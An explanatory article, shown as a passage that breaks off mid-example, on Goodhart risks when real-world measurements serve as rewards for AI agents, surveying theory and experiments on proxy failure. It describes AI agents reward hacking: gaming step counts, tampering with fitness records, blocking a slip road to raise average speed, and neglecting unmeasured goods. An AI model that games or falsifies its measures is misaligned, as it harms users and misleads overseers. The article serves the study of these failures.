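# Goodhart Risks of Real-World Measurements Used as Rewards for AI Agents

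## What are grounded rewards, and who wants to train AI on them?

A grounded reward is a training signal for an AI agent that comes from the world rather than from someone's opinion of the agent, such as a heart-rate reading, an exam mark or a bank balance. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games, where nobody disputes the score. Since 2025, two of its leading researchers have urged the field to apply it to health, education, science and business, using measurements from those domains as rewards. Both have since founded companies around the idea that AI should learn from its own experience.

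### How an agent learns from reward

A fitness assistant on someone's phone is an example of an agent. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the phone's sensors and the person carrying it. At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as last night's sleep data), chooses an action (such as suggesting a run), and then receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely and those that led to low reward less likely.

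The agent does not chase the next reward alone. Training maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. It sets the agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards still matter. With one step a day and γ = 0.9, a reward a hundred days away has almost no weight, about 0.00003 of its face value. With γ = 0.99 it keeps 37 per cent.

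Small changes in the discount factor γ can reverse the agent's advice. Suppose an easy day gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while a hard workout gives −1 now, because of sore legs and bad sleep, and then 0.1 a day for thirty days. At γ = 0.9 the workout's return is about −0.14, so the agent recommends the easy day. At γ = 0.99 it is about 1.58, so the agent recommends the workout.

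An agent with a long horizon needs to learn along the way. Many methods therefore have it learn a value function, which estimates the return it can expect from its current situation. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to its discounted estimate for the new situation, then moves its old estimate towards that sum. A fitness assistant could use one good week to learn that the previous week's advice was worth repeating, long before the final results are in.

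### The case for grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful text to learn from, and that agents should instead learn mainly from data they generate by acting in the world over months or years. Silver led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in founding the field. They released the paper in April 2025 as a chapter for a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*.

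Silver and Sutton observe that developers of language models typically rely on human "prejudgement", in which an expert scores the agent's proposal, or picks the best of several, before anyone has seen the consequences. For a health agent, a doctor would rate the advice. A grounded reward would instead be based on the patient's resting heart rate, measured after the advice has had time to take effect.

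Prejudged rewards limit the agent to what its raters can appreciate. If it finds a training plan that works better than anything in the textbooks but looks odd to the expert, the plan scores badly and the agent learns to drop it. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Their evidence that agents can get past it comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games.

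Those results do show that an agent can surpass its teachers. They are weaker support for training a health agent this way, because a heart-rate monitor, unlike a proof checker, does not measure exactly what its user wants. Silver and Sutton partly concede this, writing that agents like AlphaZero never made the leap from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems with "seemingly ill-defined rewards". An expert who reads a suggestion before anyone acts on it may block a good idea, but can also stop a harmful one. An agent that learns only from heart-rate readings loses that check unless its designers put it back.

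People can still supply grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good, that a workout was exhausting or that a headache has eased, because the user has experienced the consequence being reported. But the boundary between grounded rewards and raters' judgments is not sharp. Silver and Sutton also list "likes" as a grounded signal, yet someone who likes a piece of advice on first reading knows no more about its effects than an expert rater would.

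Their examples pair a goal with something an agent could observe in the world. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's might be exam results. An agent working against global warming might learn from measured carbon dioxide levels, and one looking for stronger materials from the tensile strength or stiffness calculated by a materials simulator. Because a simulator is a model of the world, "grounded" in their usage can include simulated results. They also list many other candidates, including profit, sales, income, stocks, productivity, website visits, energy consumption, hunger, and pleasure and pain.

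In the design Silver and Sutton sketch, a neural network computes the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with its user and environment. Different users could therefore have different rewards. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For a user who wants help with Spanish, it might be based on Spanish exam results. The reward would then change over time based on the user's satisfaction.

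The ambition to build broadly capable AI from grounded rewards rests on a hypothesis that Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed in the 2021 paper "Reward is enough". They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal in a complex environment may demand many different skills. If so, a single grounded signal might be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence in an agent that optimises it well enough. But the hypothesis concerns only ability, so an agent that learns from step counts could become very capable and would use all of that ability to increase step counts.

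### Who is pursuing it in 2026

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It wants to build a "superlearner", a system that discovers knowledge through its own experience. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, calls this Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major fundraising). The British government also invested, through its fund Sovereign AI (2026).

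So far, Ineffable's backers and partners seem to describe learning mainly in simulation. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia, name the "Era of Experience" as the company's guide. They describe an agent that starts with no human data and learns "in a world built to teach it", which suggests an artificial environment. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which is working with Ineffable on its computing systems, describes future models that learn "through simulation and experience". Neither account names a health reading, an exam result or a bank balance as a reward. Ineffable had no product in June, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

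Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company. Their work is based on what they call the big world hypothesis. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* summarises this as the view that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance. On this view, an agent must keep learning while it is in use. Oak Lab's algorithms learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it.

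The two founders explained their doubts about simulation in a Sequoia podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it will be small, and so will the world it generates. Javed objects to the human labour involved, since a simulator that engineers build improves only when they notice an error. He accepts that agents should plan inside simulators, so long as they build the simulators themselves from their own experience and keep correcting them.

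Sutton and Javed's examples of learners include robots, a drone that steers by echolocation, a system that routes data across the internet, and a phone assistant that learns what its owner wants. All of these would take their signals from the real world. But Sutton and Javed say more about how agents should learn than about what should reward them, and choosing a reward is much harder for some of these agents than for others. It is easy for internet routing, because engineers already track delays and lost data, but harder for the phone assistant, because no instrument measures what its owner wants.

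The health coach and the Spanish tutor remain illustrations, and neither company has presented one as a product. They are still the right cases to examine, because they bring the proposal closest to ordinary life and their rewards are furthest from what people care about.

### Proxy, goal and three kinds of failure

The goal is what the designer or user actually wants, such as good health. The proxy is the measurement that stands in for it, such as resting heart rate. Every r in the formula is a reading of the proxy, so the return doesn't include the goal itself. This does no harm while the proxy and the goal improve together. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it.

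A measured reward can diverge from the user's goal. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the agent's reward is the daily step count on the user's phone.

The agent might persuade the user to shuffle around the kitchen at bedtime until the step count reaches 10,000. This is gaming, which means raising the proxy through real actions that do not serve the goal, without tampering with the measuring system.

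If the agent has access to the fitness app's records, it might instead add 4,000 steps to the day's total. This is measurement tampering, which is any interference with the sensor, the record or the people who report the result. Researchers call both gaming and tampering "reward hacking" when a trained agent does them.

Or the agent might fill every evening with long walks, so that the user gets fitter but stops seeing friends. Friendship here is an unmeasured good, something people value that the reward does not include, and the failure is neglect.

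The three cases need different remedies. After the kitchen shuffling, the step count is accurate but the user is hardly any fitter. After the false entry, the count is wrong. After the long walks, the count is accurate and the user is fitter, so a doctor would find a problem only by asking about the user's social life. A tamper-proof step counter would prevent the false entry but not the shuffling or the lost evenings. Adding sleep duration to the reward, as Silver and Sutton suggest for fitness, might discourage exercise at bedtime, but that reward also leaves out time with friends.

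Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks". Agents that act on their own for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also describe some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice that it is causing distress and change course, its designers can correct a bad reward function step by step, and real-world trials take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement. They compare correcting rewards to how people revise the targets they set for one another after seeing others "gaming the system" or "neglecting long-term well-being", and add that neither process guarantees perfect alignment. They suggest that even in the extreme case of an agent that maximises paperclips, signs of human concern could prompt a change to the reward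 function before production consumed all of the Earth's resources. They do not discuss tampering, although the agents they describe could run code and operate the digital systems that hold their users' records.

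## When does optimising a measure stop helping what it measures?

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975 about the United Kingdom's attempts to manage its money supply. Economists had noticed stable relationships between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and policymakers hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society bases its decisions on a number, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the two men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first.

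The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin a year earlier. The wording is too strong, because resting heart rate, for example, still carries information about fitness after an agent starts trying to lower it. For a grounded reward, it matters how far the agent can improve the reading before the user's health stops improving, and whether health then levels off or gets worse.

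### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens because choosing the highest score selects partly for luck. Suppose a fitness assistant tries twenty training plans and keeps the one after which resting heart rate fell most. That plan is probably good, but it probably also benefited from luck, such as a calm month at work. It will therefore tend to lower heart rate less when used again, even though nobody gamed the measure.

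Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone compared it with the goal. Among people who walk between 3,000 and 10,000 steps a day, more steps may well be associated with better health. An agent that gets its user to walk 40,000 steps a day has left that range, and the extra steps may cause injuries.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Spanish exam results and knowledge of Spanish usually rise together because study improves both, but a tutor that drills exam technique can raise results without improving knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant also count a teacher altering grades as causal Goodhart, so their category includes measurement tampering as well as gaming.

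Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Suppose an agent's reward is the number of visits to a website, and it pays other sites for each visitor they send. Some of those sites will send bots. The standard example is a story, possibly a legend, about British officials in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them.

The agent can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured what happens when language models optimise a learned judge of their answers, uses the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where a policy actively manipulates its own proxy. The models in those experiments were too weak to do this, and the paper warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

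### What a high score is worth when the error is ordinary

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Call an option's value to the user V and its score on the proxy U. The score equals the value plus an error, E:

U = V + E

Suppose that V and E are independent, that both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that both average zero. Then, among options that score u on the proxy, the average value to the user is

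u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between options. It follows from a standard fact about normal variables, that the best estimate of V from U is u times the covariance of U and V, divided by the variance of U. Because the error is independent of the value, that covariance is just var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(E).

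Suppose the true effect of training plans on resting heart rate varies with a standard deviation of 2 beats per minute, and hot nights, coffee and stress add measurement error with the same standard deviation. Both variances are 4, so on average half of a plan's apparent advantage is real. A plan that looks 6 beats better than average is really about 3 better. If the agent searches longer and finds a plan that looks 10 beats better, the real figure is about 5. The overestimate has grown from 3 beats to 5, but so has the benefit to the user. Error of this kind makes the agent overestimate what it has achieved, but it never makes further optimisation harmful.

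It is also easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in building AI agents, recommends "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each score towards the average according to how noisy it is. The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose plan A looks 6 beats better after one week, and plan B looks 5 beats better after ten. Averaging over ten weeks cuts the error variance from 4 to 0.4, so the shrunken scores are about 3 for plan A and 4.5 for plan B. An agent that learns from the raw scores would choose plan A.

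Independence is a bigger assumption than it looks. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to errors that vary with the goal. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, the fraction becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The fraction can be negative. Suppose a sleep tracker counts lying still as sleep. The worst sleepers lie awake longest, so the tracker overstates their sleep the most. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and an extra hour on the tracker goes with fifteen minutes less real sleep. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume in their theorem that the goal varies more than the error does, which rules out such cases. This condition is useful for a designer to check, because if options differ more in their real effects than in their measurement errors, then under a normal distribution a higher score still means a better option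 on average, even when the errors depend on the goal.

### Why rare, huge errors are worse

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike human height. Heavy tails affect how a very high score should be interpreted.

Suppose V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an agent has found an option that scores 10. If the error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, value and error most likely contributed about 5 each. That combination is around ten billion times likelier than an average value with an error of 10. Suppose instead that the error exceeds any large number x with probability 1/x³. The chance of an error above 10 is then one in a thousand, while the chance that value and error are both above 5 is about one in 400 million. The score almost certainly comes from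 the error, and the option's value to the user is probably about average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a measure's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields options no better than average. "Catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation achieves nothing. If the error is independent and light-tailed, the selected options keep improving as long as the goal has room to grow. Heavy-tailed error also undermines the common safeguard of penalising an agent for straying from a trusted policy, because the agent can follow that policy nearly all the time and still collect an enormous false reward on rare occasions.

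Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which score text and are used to train language models. They scored tens of thousands of texts and searched for ones with unusually high rewards. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Grounded rewards may have different tails, which also vary from one measure to another. An exam mark cannot exceed 100, so a single extreme result can do only limited damage. Profit has no such ceiling, and Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would not fix this, because a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

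*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of heavy tails depends on whether the error's tail is heavier than the goal's. If the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the very best options. For example, an extraordinary profit could come from an extraordinarily useful product or from extraordinary luck, and the theory favours optimising profit only where extraordinarily useful products are the more common cause.

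Their results also show that a high correlation between proxy and goal guarantees little. For a goal with limited range and an error with a power-law tail, they suggest a rule of thumb for how selective an agent can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, it should pick from at least the top 49 per cent of options. With 0.99, it can narrow its choice to the top 14 per cent. Picking from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995, which few health or education measures come close to.

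El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a simulation of a recommender system whose users drift towards liking whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the candidates was 56,539. They caution that such a simple model proves nothing about real systems. The simulation is still relevant to health and tutoring agents, because they also change the people they measure.

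Optimising a reward can lower quality even without a heavy tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator with three possible outputs. It produces the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third output, so the outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before optimisation, the reward tracks quality well, with a correlation of about 0.88. Fully optimising for the reward makes the generator produce only the third output, which has the lowest quality.

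Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of the goal. The measure is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so optimising the score stops improving the goal. They suspect that dependence between error and goal also explains why quality fell in the 2022 scaling-law experiments, even though the reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

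Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into four:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal as the proxy rises | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its best value, and the proxy stays informative | Goal has a heavy tail, error has a light one |
| Benign | It approaches its best value, although the proxy distinguishes less and less well among top options | Both have light tails, and the goal varies more than the error |
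| Weak | It stalls below its best value | Goal has a light tail, independent error has a heavy one |
| Strong | It falls towards its worst value | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is poorest |

In the benign case, optimising the proxy still helps, but someone who looks only at the top-scoring options may find almost no correlation between proxy and goal and wrongly conclude that the proxy has failed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies a similar scale to AI training in general and adds that training also introduces error because it does not produce a system that exactly satisfies its objective.

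### Could a designer choose a proxy that never conflicts with the goal?

One response to proxy error is to look for a proxy that simplifies the goal without ever contradicting it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions, here the proxy and the goal, hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the goal, and unhackable otherwise.

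The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this is safe, since no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the reverse. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

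That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, a policy that cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, has a proxy score of 0.6 and a true value of 0.6. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy despite its lower true value.

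Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, any two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. An agent that can adjust those frequencies a little in any direction can always raise one weighted sum while lowering the other, unless the two sets of weights produce the same ranking. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. A reward built from heart rate, sleep and steps is therefore hackable with respect to health unless it ranks every possible way of treating the user exactly by its effect on health.

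Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. One conflicting pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely the agent is to find it, so an agent may never hack a hackable proxy. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the goal, though these may be unlikely to arise. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also prove that if the agent has only a finite list of policies, some proxy always simplifies the goal or refines it without conflict, though it may not be possible to measure that proxy.

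*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, by comparing the agent with a base policy such as ordinary human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the goal under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy achieves the goal less well than the base policy would. A fitness assistant would be reward hacking if its users ended up less healthy than they would have been without it. This is closer to what a user would ask about, and a designer can sometimes prevent hacking in this weaker sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that such hacking cannot occur once its procedure has corrected the reward.

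### Why the goal rises first and falls later

Optimising a proxy can help for a long time before the proxy conflicts with the goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with geometry. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for every pairing of situation and action. The points for all possible policies fill a convex region, a solid shape with no dents, whose flat sides mark the limits of what the agent can do. The region's corners are policies that never act at random.

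A reward function is a direction in this space, because a policy's return rises steadily as its point moves that way. The angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's measures how much they differ. At zero degrees, they rank policies in the same order. At any angle below 90 degrees, moving a policy's point straight in the proxy's direction also increases its return on the goal.

Training usually starts inside the region, where the agent can move directly in the proxy's direction, and the goal improves as it does. Once the agent reaches the region's boundary, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary, which may lead away from the goal.

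Suppose a user has three hours a week for exercise, which an assistant divides between walking and strength training. The goal gains 1 point per hour of walking and 1.5 per hour of strength training. The proxy, a step count, gains 1 point per hour of walking and 0.5 per hour of strength training. The directions in which the goal and the proxy rise fastest are about 30 degrees apart. An agent that starts from no exercise and climbs the proxy as steeply as it can will add two hours of walking for each hour of strength training. When it has filled the three hours, with two of walking and one of strength training, the goal has risen from 0 to 3.5. The agent can still raise the step count by replacing strength training, which adds fewer steps, with walking, so it continues until all three hours are walking. This raises the proxy from 2.5 to 3 but lowers the goal from 3.5 to 3. The best plan for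 this user, three hours of strength training, would have scored 4.5 on the goal.

Whether the goal falls at a wall also depends on the wall's angle. The goal can fall only if the angle between the goal's direction and the proxy's is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the wall's perpendicular. In the example, the first angle is 30 degrees and the second is about 18, so the goal can fall. The second angle shrinks with each new wall on the path, so a small disagreement between the goal and the proxy that did no harm early in training can start to matter later.

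Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, including grids, a cliff edge, branching trees and randomly generated environments. For each goal they made ten proxies by mixing in progressively more of an unrelated reward. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often a heart-rate reward would fail, but it does show that the fall is common but not inevitable. They also found that the fall was less severe in agents with short horizons.

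They then derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer states the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the goal. During training, the algorithm tracks how much the proxy increases per unit of distance the policy moves through the region, a rate that drops at each wall. Training stops once this rate falls below its unobstructed value multiplied by the sine of the stated angle, because the next step would then harm at least one possible goal within that angle of the proxy.

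In the exercise example, the rate at the wall is 32 per cent of its starting value. If the designer states 30 degrees, the threshold is the sine of that angle, or 50 per cent, so the agent stops at two hours of walking and one of strength training, where the goal is at its peak for that path. If the designer states 10 degrees, the threshold is 17 per cent, so the agent carries on and the goal drops. But if strength training were really worth only 0.7 an hour, replacing it with walking would have raised the goal from 2.7 to 3, and stopping at the wall would have given up a tenth of what the agent could achieve.

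In the experiments, early stopping prevented the fall in true reward every time, but on average it gave up between 10 per cent of that reward in randomly generated environments and 44 per cent in the cliff environment. It gives up this much because the rule guards against the worst goal that the stated angle allows, and the real goal is usually less adverse. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate check, such as expert judgement. That seems feasible for a language tutor, where an examiner could talk to a sample of students, but it is much harder for lifelong health. Underestimating the angle may do as much harm as having no rule. The calculation also needs an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which is straightforward to get in a grid but very hard to get for a person's life.

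### Early experiments with more capable agents

The geometry suggests that a better optimiser gets further along the path and meets more walls. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already tested the effect of capability in four simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxies and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations.

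In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Small networks merged the cars they controlled, slightly slowing the traffic. Larger networks parked a car on the slip road so that everyone on the main road could drive past at full speed. Average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because some people never got onto the motorway.

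*Correlated Proxies* reports that higher average speed goes with shorter journeys under ordinary human driving. When the agents drove, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the goal of shorter journeys. Traffic was the exception, because in most of their environments reward hacking occurred while proxy and goal still had a strong positive correlation.

The insulin case is the closest to a grounded health reward, and its result depends on whose goal counts. The agent read a simulated patient's blood glucose every five minutes and chose an insulin dose. Its proxy was a clinical score for the risk of dangerous glucose levels. Larger networks reduced that risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true goal to be the total cost to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. The larger networks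 did worse by that measure, though a patient with free insulin would consider them a success.

Four of the nine proxies caused no such decline. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. These experiments are several years old and used small networks in simulations, but they still show that the same kind of flaw can be harmless in one task and harmful in another, with little warning in the proxy itself. More recently, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in language models, where strong optimisation drives them towards outputs that were scarce in their evaluator's training data and whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

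### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. Three health readings carry far too little information about everything a person cares about to meet that condition.

The same work also contains what it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on present performance, provided that the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. This is an existence result, so it doesn't identify the right proxy or the right constraint. It does mean that optimising a crude measure a little can help even when optimising it without limit would do harm.

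A grounded reward is probably safest when used to choose among a modest number of ordinary options. For example, a fitness assistant might use heart-rate readings averaged over several weeks to pick from ten doctor-approved workouts. None of these workouts can push the average far outside its usual range. Errors in the readings come mainly from weather and sensors, which the assistant does not control, so they are roughly independent of its choices. If it picks wrongly, the user still gets an approved workout.

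The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would give up most of these protections. Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that no expert would have suggested, and nobody has compared the proxy with the goal for those strategies. The agent's own actions would also shape the errors over months of interaction, as in the recommender simulation. Some of the strategies it finds may still be excellent. But the proxy rises both before and after the point where the goal starts to fall, so nobody can tell from the reward alone whether the agent has passed that point.

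## What happens to the things nobody measures?

The fitness assistant that fills every evening with long walks leaves its user less time for friends because its reward doesn't include friendship. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs and found that even when an employer can measure part of a job perfectly, it may be best not to tie pay to that measurement.

### Why an employer might ignore a good measure

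The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage when employers could pay for results. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only a measure of performance on some of the tasks, and pays

w = αx + β

where w is the wage, x is measured performance, β is a fixed sum and α (alpha) is the bonus for each unit of x. Effort costs the worker something, and each extra hour costs more than the last. The worker keeps adding hours to a task until the pay for one more hour no longer covers its cost.

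Suppose the tasks require the same kind of attention, so an hour of work is equally demanding whichever task the worker spends it on. If only the measured task earns a bonus, however small, the worker puts all their effort into it, because each hour there earns more. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, so a worker on a fixed wage does that amount and splits it between the tasks as the employer asks.

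Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even though delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do include such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom explain by saying that commercial buyers can better specify and monitor quality.

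In a simple example, a worker divides ten units of effort between task A, which the employer measures, and task B, which nobody measures. The value of the work is √a + √b, where a and b are the effort spent on each task, so each task has diminishing returns.

| Effort on a and b | Measured value, √a | Total value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
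| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Putting all the effort into task a raises the measured value by 41 per cent and cuts the total by 29 per cent. Most of that loss comes from the last units of effort moved away from task b. Moving from an even split to 8 units on task a and 2 on task b raises the measured value by 26 per cent and cuts the total by only 5 per cent, because the first units taken from task b are the least valuable. A bonus can also make people work harder, but in this example a worker who did only task a would have to double their effort, to 20 units, to match the original total.

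When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus is worth paying. If the measure is exact, the best rate in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model comes to

α = V₁ − kV₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the number of units the worker drops from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If both values are 1 and k is 0.6, the best rate is 0.4. If k is greater than 1, any bonus does net harm. If the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the employer should pay more than V₁. For a fitness assistant, exercise and sleep may well help each other, while exercise and seeing friends compete for the same evenings. A better step counter would not change this, because the formula already assumes a perfect measure.

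Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two ways to protect unmeasured work besides cutting the bonus. An employer can restrict what the worker does, for example by banning private business in working hours. It can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to someone on a fixed wage. Strong incentives can also be safe if the worker bears the unmeasured consequences. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Unlike a salaried manager, a franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value.

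The management scholar Steven Kerr named the problem in the title of his 1975 essay, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

### The same problem with an AI agent

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the AI version, in which a robot replaces the worker. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, such as fitness, friendship and savings, that together make up everything the user cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources such as time and money are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The user can include only some of the attributes in the robot's reward. The robot then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until it can't raise the reward any further.

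They first prove that if this process settles down, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. That would increase the reward, so the process could not have settled yet.

In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed reward that leaves out an attribute will eventually push the user's welfare below any given level. This is true regardless of which attributes the user picked or which algorithm the robot runs. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad for the user. This holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to welfare and each further increase in an attribute adds a benefit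 that shrinks towards nothing but uses an amount of resources that does not. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Where the first condition fails, they show that some incomplete reward avoids this outcome.

They illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, the two that are easiest to measure.

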